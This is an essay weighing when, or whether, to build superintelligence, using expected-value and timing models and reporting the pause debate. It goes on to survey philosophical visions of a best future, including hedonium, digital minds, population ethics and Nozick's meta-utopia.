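A more serious cost is that a civilisation might not survive the wait. If engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers add up to a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, that risk costs about 5.5 million times as much as the vanishing galaxies. On a linear view, where nearly all the value comes after superintelligence, let *h* be the fraction of the future's expected value that each year of waiting loses. Let P be the risk that superintelligence would cause extinction if people built it now, and suppose that safety research reduces P at a rate *r*. Another year of waiting then gains about *r*P and costs about *h*(1 − P). The two are equal, and waiting stops being worthwhile,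 when

P = h/(r + h)

Suppose the risk from superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, so that *r* is about 0.105. If the yearly risk from other causes is 0.1%, the best wait is about 38 years, by which time the risk from superintelligence is 0.9%. If the vanishing galaxies were the only loss from waiting, the best wait would be about 185 years. Real safety research won't improve at a steady rate for that long, and it may stall. But with these numbers, even someone who thinks superintelligence is essential to a great future should want to wait decades or centuries.

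### What giving it up costs

Now suppose people must choose between building superintelligence and renouncing it for good. Renunciation guarantees a future of value *v*. Building gives a probability *p* of a near-best future, which we can treat as worth 1, and otherwise leads to extinction, which is worth 0. Building has the higher expected value when

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 > v, or simply p > v

On a bounded view that values common-sense utopia at 0.8 and a near-best future at 1, building superintelligence is better than giving it up only if the chance of success is above 80%. If a near-best future is worth 0.9, the required chance rises to 89%. On a linear view, a civilisation that fills one galaxy achieves about one 20-billionth of the possible value, so building superintelligence is better than giving it up even if it has a 99.99999999% chance of killing everyone.

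This extreme result depends on assuming that people without superintelligence would never leave their own galaxy. If they could settle half the reachable galaxies and use them half as well as possible, *v* would be 0.25 even on a linear view, and building superintelligence would be justified only if it had more than a 25% chance of success. The guarantee is also unrealistic, since a society that renounces superintelligence may die out for other reasons or fail to keep its promise. If it has only a 50% chance of achieving *v*, the chance of success needed to justify building falls by half.

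The comparison also leaves out the option of building later. On the linear view, suppose the chance of success is 10% now but would be 90% after a thousand years of research. With a yearly extinction risk of 0.01% from other causes, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving the wait. Waiting and then building is worth about 0.81, building now is worth 0.1, and renouncing is worth one 20-billionth. The linear view therefore gives very strong reasons not to renounce superintelligence and, if research helps this much, equally clear reasons to wait before building it.

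Some outcomes could be worse than extinction, such as a future in which a superintelligence creates vast numbers of suffering minds. If building has a probability *q* of an outcome worth −*b*, it is better than renouncing only when

p > v + qb

The table gives the chance of success that building needs when *q* is 1%.

| Value of renunciation | No outcome worse than extinction | 1% chance of −1 | 1% chance of −10 | 1% chance of −100 |
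| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 (bounded view) | 80% | 81% | 90% | no chance is high enough |
| One 20-billionth (linear view) | one in 20 billion | just over 1% | just over 10% | no chance is high enough |

On the linear view, if building superintelligence carries a 1% chance of a future as bad as the best one is good, the chance of a near-best future must be 200 million times as high to justify building it. The value of renunciation then hardly matters, and the decision depends on how the chance of a near-best future compares with the chance and badness of a terrible one. Renunciation may also lead to a terrible future, such as a permanent dictatorship that enforces it. If so, only the difference between the risk from building and the risk from renunciation counts against building.

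### If only people now alive count

All of this gives full weight to people who don't yet exist. On a person-affecting view, only how things go for particular people matters, so failing to create happy people harms nobody. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on such a view, if nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction is bad mainly because it cuts an average of 40 years from each life. That would be a terrible disaster, but of roughly the same order as poverty and disease. If some people alive today might live that long, speed matters as well as safety, because anyone who dies before then misses the benefits. He thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of anyone now alive living that long below 1%.

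His 2026 paper makes the trade-off precise. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If building superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

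By the earlier comparison, giving up superintelligence is worth 40/1,400, or about 0.029, as much as success. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

The 97% depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if each of those years were also twice as good as a year of life now.

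Bostrom then lets people choose when to build. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 beforehand and m₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards. The risk from superintelligence starts at p₀ and falls at a rate *r*. The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no wait at all if this is negative. His formula gives these results:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
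| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | build now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | build now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is nearly pointless if safety research is very slow, unless the initial risk is high, and a long wait is unnecessary if research is very fast. In the middle case, the best choice on the person-affecting view is to wait 9.4 years and then accept a 19% risk of extinction. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the best wait on the linear view was 38 or 185 years. The two calculations have almost the same form and differ mainly in the yearly loss from waiting, which is the death of 2.5% of the people who matter on the person-affecting view and far smaller on the linear one.

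The model's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for short delays. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die each year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. A rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths a year. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people die late in life. With a death rate of 1%, which allows for today's population growing older, the recommended wait in the middle case rises from 9.4 years to about 17.

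Bostrom also finds that people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, though this reverses if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Aversion to risk also lengthens the wait. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. If we apply his middle estimate of this aversion to undiscounted years of life, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 93% in the simple choice between building superintelligence now and never building it.

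The timing of safety research may matter more. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they deploy it widely, because they can then test the system itself and use it to help with the research. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should also base the length of the pause on test results rather than fix it in advance.

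People's interests differ too. Old, ill or poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would favour building sooner. But Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that ordinary research would soon slow ageing by 90%. One reader complained that he never examines how likely this is, even though it would change his conclusions so much.

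Other readers asked why Bostrom had chosen this perspective, since his earlier work stressed future generations. One reply was that governments usually take an even narrower view, giving little weight to people in other countries. In his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he had also planned to analyse timing from an impersonal perspective, and that other important factors would affect which date is best overall.

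### How a pause could go wrong

In the models, someone can choose how long to delay, but a real pause might last too long. Bostrom compares the danger to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, the immediate risk may seem larger than it did from a distance. The people in charge may also always be fairly young and healthy, so waiting would always suit them.

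Suppose a pause would raise the chance of success from 50% to 90%, but has a probability *k* of becoming permanent. On a linear view where permanent renunciation is worth almost nothing, the pause is worthwhile if (1 − *k*) × 0.9 is more than 0.5, so *k* must be below 44%. On the bounded view, where renunciation is worth 0.8, the pause is better whatever *k* is, because even a permanent pause is better than a 50% chance of extinction.

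The danger that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. A leading company that stops to do extra safety work can wait only until a competitor catches up. A government ban can last longer, especially if it comes from a political movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. A strictly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because it leaves nowhere for the work to continue.

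A loosely enforced ban may instead push the work to secret projects, less careful developers or countries that refuse to cooperate. An exemption for national security could shift it from companies to the military. The risk of work moving elsewhere is one of the main reasons Amodei (2026) gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had called building AI too fast reckless and argued for slowing its progress.

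The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants a much longer delay. In July it proposed that the world put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). At Ord's rate, we would lose about 50 galaxies out of 20 billion over those 14 years. The group's Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, he thinks the United States should resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing the race.

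Much of this disagreement is about how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If safety research reduced risk by 10% a year, a country that spent a full year's lead on it would only cut a 50% risk to 45%. A pause by one country would achieve much more if Bostrom is right that safety research speeds up sharply once developers have the system to study.

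Actual delays have been far shorter. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off training a model. In a passage of the essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says Anthropic delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. He calls the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

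Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help develop the next one. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept this wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

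If superintelligence would end nearly all deaths, delaying it by two or three days would result in between 340,000 and 510,000 more deaths. In the same time, the expansion of space would put about a fortieth of one galaxy out of reach. Someone who counts only existing people could reasonably consider even this short delay a serious loss unless it makes AI noticeably safer, while on a linear view almost any gain in safety would justify it.

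### Whether to trust expected value

The break-even calculation also assumes that people should choose whatever has the highest expected value, which on a linear view leads to fanaticism. Someone might try to avoid fanaticism by ignoring any probability below one in a million.

Ignoring tiny probabilities rules out the most extreme gambles but doesn't justify giving up superintelligence in general. A 10% chance of a near-best future isn't tiny, and on the linear view, building superintelligence at those odds still has two billion times the expected value of staying in one galaxy. This gamble is hard to accept because it has a 90% chance of killing everyone, and most people never agreed to the risk.

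*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) explores a rule based on stochastic dominance, which demands less than maximising expected value. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Taken alone, neither renouncing superintelligence nor building it dominates, because building has the better chance of reaching the highest levels, while renouncing has the better chance of securing at least one galaxy's worth of value. The rule would then permit either.

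The answer can change if we count value everywhere in the universe and are very unsure how much there already is. The paper cites evidence that the whole universe is at least 251 times as large as the region in which galaxies recede from us more slowly than light, and it could be vastly larger. When the total is this uncertain, losing one guaranteed galaxy hardly changes the chance of reaching any particular level of value, but a good chance of gaining billions of galaxies changes it much more. Building could then dominate renunciation if its chance of success were 10%, though the rule might still permit refusing to build if the chance were one in ten billion.

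## What a best possible future might contain

The calculations so far give the best feasible future a value of 1 without describing it. People who have tried to describe it disagree about what makes a life go well, how many lives there should be, and whether beings like us should live them.

### A universe of pure pleasure

Hedonists believe that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go better or worse. If they are right, and more good lives are always better, the best future contains as much pleasure and as little pain as matter and energy allow. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman coined *hedonium* for computers that run whatever conscious programs produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. Computers that produce the most pain are called *dolorium*. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* distinguishes hedonium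 from *utilitronium*, which can mean matter that produces whatever is ultimately valuable, such as satisfied preferences.

A universe of hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, might have no speech, art or friendship, only one blissful program running on computers around every star. A hedonist could still judge it far better than any number of happy human societies, because our brains evolved to keep us alive rather than to produce pleasure efficiently.

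Shulman wanted to know whether pain is cheaper to produce than pleasure. Let H be the pleasure that hedonium produces per joule, and D the pain that dolorium produces per joule. A civilisation that spends *x* joules on hedonium and *y* on dolorium produces a net amount of

Hx − Dy

If H equals D, the result is positive whenever more energy goes into pleasure than into pain, and even quite weak benevolence should achieve that. If D were ten times H, using 9% of the energy for dolorium would cancel almost all the pleasure from the other 91%.

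Shulman expects H and D to be equal. Our worst pains seem stronger than our greatest pleasures, which he attributes to evolution. An animal can lose all its chances to reproduce in a few seconds, and no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much, so it needs a stronger motive to avoid injury than to seek food or sex. Someone designing a mind for pleasure would have no reason to copy this imbalance. In the comments, the writer Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pleasant states may be more orderly and harder to maintain. Shulman replied that evolution attached pain to damage and pleasure to things going well, and that artificial minds need not work this way.

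Knutsson (2017) doubts that the question has an answer. Nobody could say whether a unit of fear takes more energy to produce than a unit of pride without knowing what the units are, and he thinks pleasure and pain pose the same problem. One proposed unit is the smallest difference in feeling that someone can notice, but a machine that accumulated enormous numbers of these tiny differences might not seem to suffer very much. He adds that even if H equals D, dolorium might be easier to build. Shulman's symmetry is a reasonable starting point if pleasure and pain are opposite directions on a single scale, but it is hard to see what evidence could confirm that.

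### The experience machine and the identical minds

The best-known thought experiment against hedonism is Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. You would choose the experiences beforehand and then forget that you chose them. If only experiences matter, you should plug in for life. Nozick thought we wouldn't, because we want to actually do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people didn't make. In 1989 he added that few parents would wish their child a life of great satisfaction that depended on false friends, insincere praise and an unfaithful partner, even if the child never found out.

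Surveys partly support him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants in one study and 71% in another preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused the machine in the first study ignored the rules, for example by worrying that it might break down. Others may simply have preferred the life they already had. When a researcher asked people to imagine that they were already in the machine, only 13% chose to leave. That figure exaggerates the preference for one's existing life, because the scenario also put their real selves in a maximum-security prison. When the scenario gave no details of their real lives, roughly half chose to leave. In another study, 55% of participants chose the machine for a stranger who had already spent half their life in it.

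People's preference for reality is much weaker than philosophers once assumed, but it still exists. If people cared only about experiences, nearly everyone should have chosen the experience machine for the stranger.

The experiment is only an indirect test of hedonium. A person who plugged in would give up plans and relationships and be deceived about it, whereas hedonium has no plans to give up and perhaps no beliefs that could be false. But hedonium lacks everything people care about except pleasure. Many philosophers think that knowledge, friendship and achievement make a life better in themselves, so on their view a universe of hedonium would miss almost everything of value. Someone could accept the machine for an unhappy stranger and still agree with these philosophers.

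In a second thought experiment, computers around every star run exact copies of one mind, which has the same blissful minute over and over. For a hedonist who adds up pleasure, the trillionth copy is worth as much as the first. Many people feel that it adds nothing, but that feeling is harder to defend when the minute is one of agony. Hardly anyone would say that running a second copy of a tortured mind does no harm because the first already exists. Duplicate pleasures should probably count in full if duplicate pains do.

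Someone who values variety can accept this and still think a universe of copies is flawed as a whole. Forethought lists the choice between similar and diverse lives among the decisions that could lose almost all the value of the future. But hedonists might have to give up little pleasure to get variety. If a million different kinds of bliss all come within 1% of the best one, a civilisation could use all of them and lose at most 1% of the pleasure. So the thought experiment is a stronger objection to uniformity than to bliss.

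### Minds that gain more than people do

Soares hopes for a universe with many kinds of mind whose abilities and joys go far beyond ours. One online essay on utopia argues for something similar, starting from the best moments of people's lives, when they often realise that life can be much better than they had thought. The essay takes these moments as proof of what is possible, and argues that they are nowhere near the limit because the human brain is so small and slow. It uses about 20 watts, and its signals travel at most a few hundred metres per second. Bostrom has made the same point by joking that apes wondering whether to evolve into humans might have listed unlimited bananas as the main advantage.

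The best human experiences show only that brains like ours can have them. Larger brains with faster signals could certainly compute more, but whether that would make their lives better depends on what makes a life good. The essay's author accepts that human values might be too narrow for us to care much about such minds.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes nine ways that digital minds could become *super-beneficiaries*, beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. Some of these work on almost any theory of wellbeing. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than we do, and so have thousands of years of experience in a single year.

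Other ways digital minds' lives could be better than ours depend on the theory of wellbeing. For hedonists, the main advantage is that designers could remove the boredom and tolerance that weaken human pleasures over time. If knowledge, friendship and achievement are good in themselves, digital minds could have more of them, with deeper friendships that last far longer and projects that never stall for lack of motivation. They could even live without ever acting wrongly, which no human adult has done.

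If wellbeing consists in getting what you want, designers could create minds that want very little. Shulman and Bostrom give the examples of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars and one that wants somebody to press a particular red button. Such a mind could be completely satisfied using almost no resources. This is as awkward for preference theories as hedonium is for hedonism. Some philosophers answer that unreasonable preferences, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass, don't count. But designers could instead create minds that want love and knowledge, and satisfy those preferences in virtual worlds using few resources.

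The best size for a mind is also uncertain. Suppose a mind that uses *r* units of resources has wellbeing *r* to the power *a*. A civilisation with R units can support R/*r* such minds, so their total wellbeing is

(R/r) × rᵃ = R × rᵃ⁻¹

If *a* is less than 1, total wellbeing is greatest when minds are as small as possible. For example, if *a* is one half, replacing one mind with a hundred that each use a hundredth of its resources multiplies total wellbeing by ten. If *a* is more than 1, a few giant minds are best. Human-sized minds are best only if the relationship between resources and wellbeing changes somewhere near our own size. That would be a surprising coincidence, though less so if our idea of wellbeing comes from human life.

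*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that one of the nine ways digital minds could be super-beneficiaries doesn't fit the definition. A super-beneficiary is a single being that gains more than a human would from the same resources. Digital minds that could copy themselves quickly and soon outnumber us would have large claims only in total. This distinction matters to anyone who doesn't think that many small claims add up to one big one. The objection doesn't apply to the other ways, such as faster thinking or more intense pleasure.

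### Whether such minds would be us, or replace us

People might hope to become these minds themselves, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that such a radical redesign could destroy a person's identity, or other things about human nature that we value. If a treatment gradually turned you into a mind the size of a planet, which remembered your present life about as well as you remember your first birthday, it would be unclear whether you had gained anything or merely been succeeded by something better off. This matters a great deal if we owe something special to people who already exist, but hardly at all if a future is good whoever lives in it.

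The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that we have moral reasons, at least as humans, not to create beings with much stronger moral claims than ours, because we might then have to give them everything. Shulman and Bostrom show that this could happen without anyone wanting to harm people. Suppose a government pays everyone, including digital minds, an equal basic income, and digital minds multiply quickly. The payment soon falls below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead counts everyone's benefits equally and seeks the most benefit per unit spent, it will choose a year of life for a digital mind over a day for a human. Digital minds would also soon have most of the votes.

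Shulman and Bostrom propose that humans and digital super-beneficiaries share resources. If the super-beneficiaries got 99.99% of all resources and humans got 0.01%, a total utilitarian would get 99.99% of what they wanted. Humans would also do extremely well, since 0.01% of the reachable universe is about two million galaxies by Ord's count. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary people might consider that share more than 90% as good as having everything.

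Keeping the agreement would be harder than reaching it. Humans would be a tiny and slow minority, so Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold it. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that designing minds to consent to human privileges may be wrong, even if the resulting society is fair. They are more comfortable with limits on copying digital minds, since human societies would surely limit reproduction too if people could make a baby every few minutes from waste material.

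### How many lives there should be

Even people who agree about what makes one life good can disagree about how many lives there should be. The total view, familiar from total utilitarianism, simply adds up everyone's wellbeing. On critical-level views, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive level. On variable-value views, such as Yew-Kwang Ng's, both the total and the average matter. With *n* people who each have wellbeing *w*, simple versions of the three are

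total: V = nw

critical-level: V = n(w − c)

variable-value: V = w × n/(n + k)

where *c* is the critical level and *k* determines how soon extra people stop adding much. Suppose a civilisation can use the same resources to support any of three populations, and that *c* is 2 and *k* is a million.

| Population | Wellbeing of each person | Total view | Critical-level view | Variable-value view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
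| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 billion | 998 million | 500 |
| 100 million | 50 | 5 billion | 4.8 billion | 49.5 |
| 10 billion | 1 | 10 billion | −10 billion | about 1 |

The columns use different scales, so only the order within each column matters. A different population is best on each view. On the total view, the best is the huge population whose lives are barely worth living, which has negative value on the critical-level view. If the total view is right, a civilisation that chose the small population would get only a tenth of the possible value, although everyone in it would be a thousand times better off than people in the huge population.

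The philosopher Derek Parfit called it repugnant that enough barely good lives could be better than a large population of wonderful ones. The alternatives avoid this conclusion but have other odd implications. With *c* at 2, adding ten billion people with wellbeing of 1 each makes things worse by 10 billion, while adding a million people in torment, with wellbeing of −100 each, makes things worse by only 102 million. So it would be better to create the tormented people than the slightly happy ones. The variable-value formula has the same problem when the existing population is very happy, because a huge number of slightly happy people lowers the average more than a few tormented ones do.

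The length of lives matters too, especially if companies start digital minds for one task and then shut them down. If each good day adds 1 unit of wellbeing, one mind that lives for 10,000 good days and 10,000 minds that live for one good day each are both worth 10,000 on the total view. On a critical-level view that subtracts 100 for each life, the long life is worth 9,900 and the short lives together are worth −990,000. But if extra years add less and less wellbeing to a life, a total utilitarian should prefer many short lives to a few very long ones.

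### Better human lives

Many people would rather improve human life than replace it with something more efficient. Around 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays on Fun Theory, which asks what sort of future would be worth living in for beings with human values. He thinks that besides happiness, people need hard problems they can solve, new things to learn, and real control over their own lives. They should also get better at things over time, and their lives should improve too.

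In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character who can edit his own mind makes himself love carving table legs. He carves thousands of them, completely absorbed. He has pleasure, satisfied preferences and a sort of achievement, but Yudkowsky considers this a sad way to spend eternity because after the first few hundred legs there is nothing deep left to learn. A reader who sees nothing wrong with the carver's life has little reason to accept Fun Theory. For those who accept it, it matters whether novelty must eventually run out.

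Control is harder to preserve than novelty when far more intelligent minds are around. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, people live in abundance among superintelligent machines called Minds, which make most of the important decisions. Yudkowsky objected that this makes people minor characters in their own history. He would prefer a superintelligence that isn't a person and works in the background, perhaps changing the basic rules people live under and then leaving them to act for themselves.

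Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* considers what people would do if superintelligence went well. In his deep utopia, no practical purpose requires human effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that he contrasts this with "shallow" utopias, where people still face scarcity and illness but handle them better. *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) points out that even self-improvement would require no effort. People could get fit from a pill instead of exercising, and an AI might be better than they are at choosing their clothes or bringing up their children.

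Bostrom offers what The Independent describes as "five rings of defence" against futility. People could still have pleasure, and richer experiences than today's, such as a deeper appreciation of nature or quantum physics. They could do things for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, as mountaineers do when they climb Everest. They could also have purposes that come from their relationships and traditions. If a friend wants a present that you made yourself, no machine can make it for you. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* mentions the related idea that a friend can give you a purpose by needing you in particular to do something.

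Artificial goals seem to be a much better substitute for sport than for being needed. If climbers could press a button at any time and stand on the summit, many would probably still climb, which suggests that artificial goals can be worth having. But if a machine would save every lost climber even when the rescue team stayed at home, the team could go on searching as a kind of game, but they would no longer be saving anyone.

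Relationships are a better defence, but only if people keep wanting things from one another. Bostrom thinks human nature would become malleable, so a person could remove the wish for handmade presents as easily as satisfy it. Nozick raised a similar worry in 1974, when he imagined a machine that changes you into whatever sort of person you wish to be, and another that produces in the world any result you would have produced. He was most disturbed by "their living of our lives for us".

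In one online story about this loss, an all-powerful machine ends scarcity overnight and sends a guide to a farmer, who learns that his crop is worthless because everyone can have as much of it as they like. The guide cures his bad knee and offers him anything he wants, but he feels that his life's work has been wasted. He may also choose to live somewhere that still requires labour. Bostrom leaves open whether such labour would satisfy him now that he knows it is optional.

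Arena Magazine criticises Bostrom for never asking how beings other than humans would fare, and says it is a fantasy that people with their present bodies and desires would rule the universe. If most future minds are digital, the human search for purpose could be a small part of what makes the future good or bad. But this is an objection to the scope of Bostrom's book, and digital minds that want to be useful might also struggle to find purpose.

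### Many utopias at once

Perhaps no single way of life or society is best for everyone, though there may be a best society for each person. In an argument that Essential Scholars (2023) summarise, Nozick lists Socrates, Buddha, Picasso, Elizabeth Taylor and dozens of other people, and adds "you, and your parents". He thinks no one kind of life could be best for all of them. He proposes a *meta-utopia*, a framework in which people form whatever communities they like and a minimal state only protects their rights. Anyone can leave a community that no longer suits them, or start a new one.

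The right to leave is least useful to those who need it most, such as children raised in closed communities, who may never learn about the alternatives. In space, distance could make leaving impossible even for adults, since the nearest other community might be millions of light years away. To preserve Nozick's framework, a civilisation would have to put a range of communities within each person's reach. That would be easier for digital minds, because one computer could hold many different societies.

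The framework also can't satisfy people whose ideals concern how others live. If some communities create minds that suffer, people who think this is terrible won't be content just because they live elsewhere. Someone who thinks every galaxy should become hedonium will regard every human community as a waste of resources. Nozick's state would protect individual rights, which might rule out torture, but only if the state counts the victims as people.

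Dividing the universe among different ideals is a larger version of the same idea. Suppose there are a hundred incompatible ideals, only one is right, and the other ninety-nine produce nothing of value. If each gets an equal share of the galaxies, then on a linear view the future is certain to be worth 0.01. Choosing one ideal at random for the whole universe gives a 1% chance of a future worth 1. The expected value is the same, but division removes the 99% chance of a worthless future. On a bounded view where a single galaxy is nearly enough, division is far better, because the right ideal is sure to get at least one. How to divide the galaxies is also contentious. Forethought warns that letting people claim whatever they reach first could leave most resources with a tiny number of owners, while equal shares could give many galaxies to people who would waste them or use them for harm.

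### Small and quiet futures

Some people think the best future would be small. People with suffering-focused views give priority to preventing suffering, and some think pleasure has no value beyond the relief it brings. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* discusses the idea that we mostly act to satisfy bothersome needs, so there may be nothing better than being perfectly content. Some followers of Epicurus likewise held that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If these views are right, hedonium is no better than an afternoon without discomfort, and filling galaxies with happy people adds only the risk that some of them will suffer.

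The standard objection to the view that only preventing suffering matters, raised by the philosopher R. N. Smart in 1958, is that a ruler who could painlessly destroy the human race would have a duty to do it. People with suffering-focused views can reply that killing violates people's rights, or that trying it would probably cause more suffering than it prevented. These are good reasons not to act, but someone who gives happiness no weight still has to say that an empty universe would be as good as one full of people who love their lives, and most people can't believe that.

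Shulman and Bostrom describe milder views, on which we have no reason to create happy people for their own sake but must make sure that the future as a whole is not bad. On these views, if some terrible lives are unavoidable, we may have a duty to create enough good ones to make up for them, which could require quite a large future.

Forethought notes that, from some environmentalist perspectives, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the universe as an eternal nature reserve. Many people share part of this intuition. It would seem wrong for the last person on Earth to burn down every forest just before dying, even though nobody would ever miss the forests, so perhaps nature has value apart from its use to anyone.

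The intuition is strongest for living things, but most of the universe may be bare rock and gas. Someone who values life might prefer to spread forests to other planets, while someone who values wilderness might not. Nature also contains a lot of pain. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) quotes a footnote in which Bostrom imagines advanced aliens who come to Earth wanting above all to preserve its ecosystem "in its natural splendor". They insist on protecting predators, including psychopaths. We would not admire the aliens for this, and a gazelle has no more reason to admire people who protect lions. The example is a weaker argument against leaving lifeless planets alone, since nothing there suffers.

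### Why descriptions of utopia repel people

Almost all these futures sound unpleasant to somebody. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky reports asking several hundred people to rate descriptions of utopia, some of which he wrote himself. None averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. The most popular one was about freedom. In it, everyone could afford whatever they wanted and do anything that didn't interfere with others. One that gave the government a large role got very low ratings, even though most respondents were on the political left.

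Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because overcoming problems gives life much of its meaning, and people form friendships by struggling and joking together. They sound homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of life, and readers imagine everyone being made to live in one of those ways. They sound alien because they leave out many small things that people value but rarely notice.

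Karnofsky's example is *Walden Two*, a novel in which people work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and music. Each detail sounds like an improvement, yet he pictures fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. He thinks the dystopia *Brave New World* gets much of its force from the same effects. A writer can avoid them by describing only freedom and choice, as Nozick does, but then readers have nothing to picture and aren't inspired. Karnofsky tries to solve this problem in a sequel, *Visualizing Utopia*.

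These reactions are poor evidence that a utopia would be bad to live in. Someone's happiest years may be dull to read about. Karnofsky suspects that a description of our world would have horrified most people a thousand years ago, though he thinks it is probably much better than theirs. The dullness and sameness may also come from the format, since no book could describe a billion different lives.

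These reactions are still some evidence about the futures themselves. If people dislike *Walden Two* because its rules forbid residents to thank one another, they have found a real flaw that a better description wouldn't remove. Hedonium would likewise contain no friendship or discovery however well it was described, so people's aversion to it has little to do with storytelling. But if the dislike of a future fades as its description gets more detailed and includes more kinds of people, the description was probably at fault.

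### Which of these futures need superintelligence

People don't need superintelligent machines to live better lives. They could have long, healthy and varied lives with good institutions, ordinary AI tools and enough time. A society without superintelligence would also largely avoid Bostrom's problem of purpose, because people would still have work that needed doing. His deep utopia does need superintelligence, or something equally capable, because its central feature is that machines can do everything better than people. Even there, life is good mostly because of human relationships and activities.

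Nozick's framework can exist at any level of technology. But a society that forbids superintelligence can't offer every way of life, because some people will want to live with superintelligent machines or become like them. If a society allows superintelligence, it has to stop the most powerful communities from taking over the rest.

Nothing in a small or quiet future requires superintelligence, though protecting that future might. A civilisation that wanted to leave the universe untouched, or free of suffering, would have to prevent everyone else from settling it for billions of years. Ordinary people might manage this if nobody else ever tried to settle it, but probably not against superintelligent rivals.

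Hedonium is a less obvious case. It need not be intelligent, and simple machines can copy it once someone has the design, but finding the design is difficult. People would have to learn which physical processes are conscious and which of those feel best. If they were wrong about which are conscious, they could fill the universe with machines that feel nothing. A superintelligence might find the design much sooner, but patient human or emulated researchers might find it too.

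The case for superintelligence is strongest if the best future consists of minds far greater than ours, some of which might be superintelligent machines. But many of Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries would need only human-level intelligence, since their advantage is that they run faster, cost less to run or are happier. A society without superintelligence could create them if its people worked out how.

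## Whether there is a best achievable world or only endless improvement

There may be no best future, although every attempt to describe one assumes that it exists. A civilisation might always be able to do better, or several futures might be so different that none of them is better than the others.

"World" here means a whole history, from now until nothing of value is left, not a society at one moment. A best world is at least as good as every other achievable world. A world is maximal if no achievable world is better. Every best world is maximal, but a maximal world may not be best, because some other achievable world might be neither better than it, nor worse, nor equally good.

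### Four ways to order the achievable worlds

| Ordering | Example values | Best world | Maximal worlds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One best world | 3, 7, 10 | the one worth 10 | the one worth 10 |
| Maximal worlds that nobody can compare | 9 for freedom and 4 for joy; 4 and 9; 3 and 3 | none | 9 and 4; 4 and 9 |
| A ceiling that no world reaches | 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ... | none | none |
| No ceiling | 1, 2, 3, ... | none | none |

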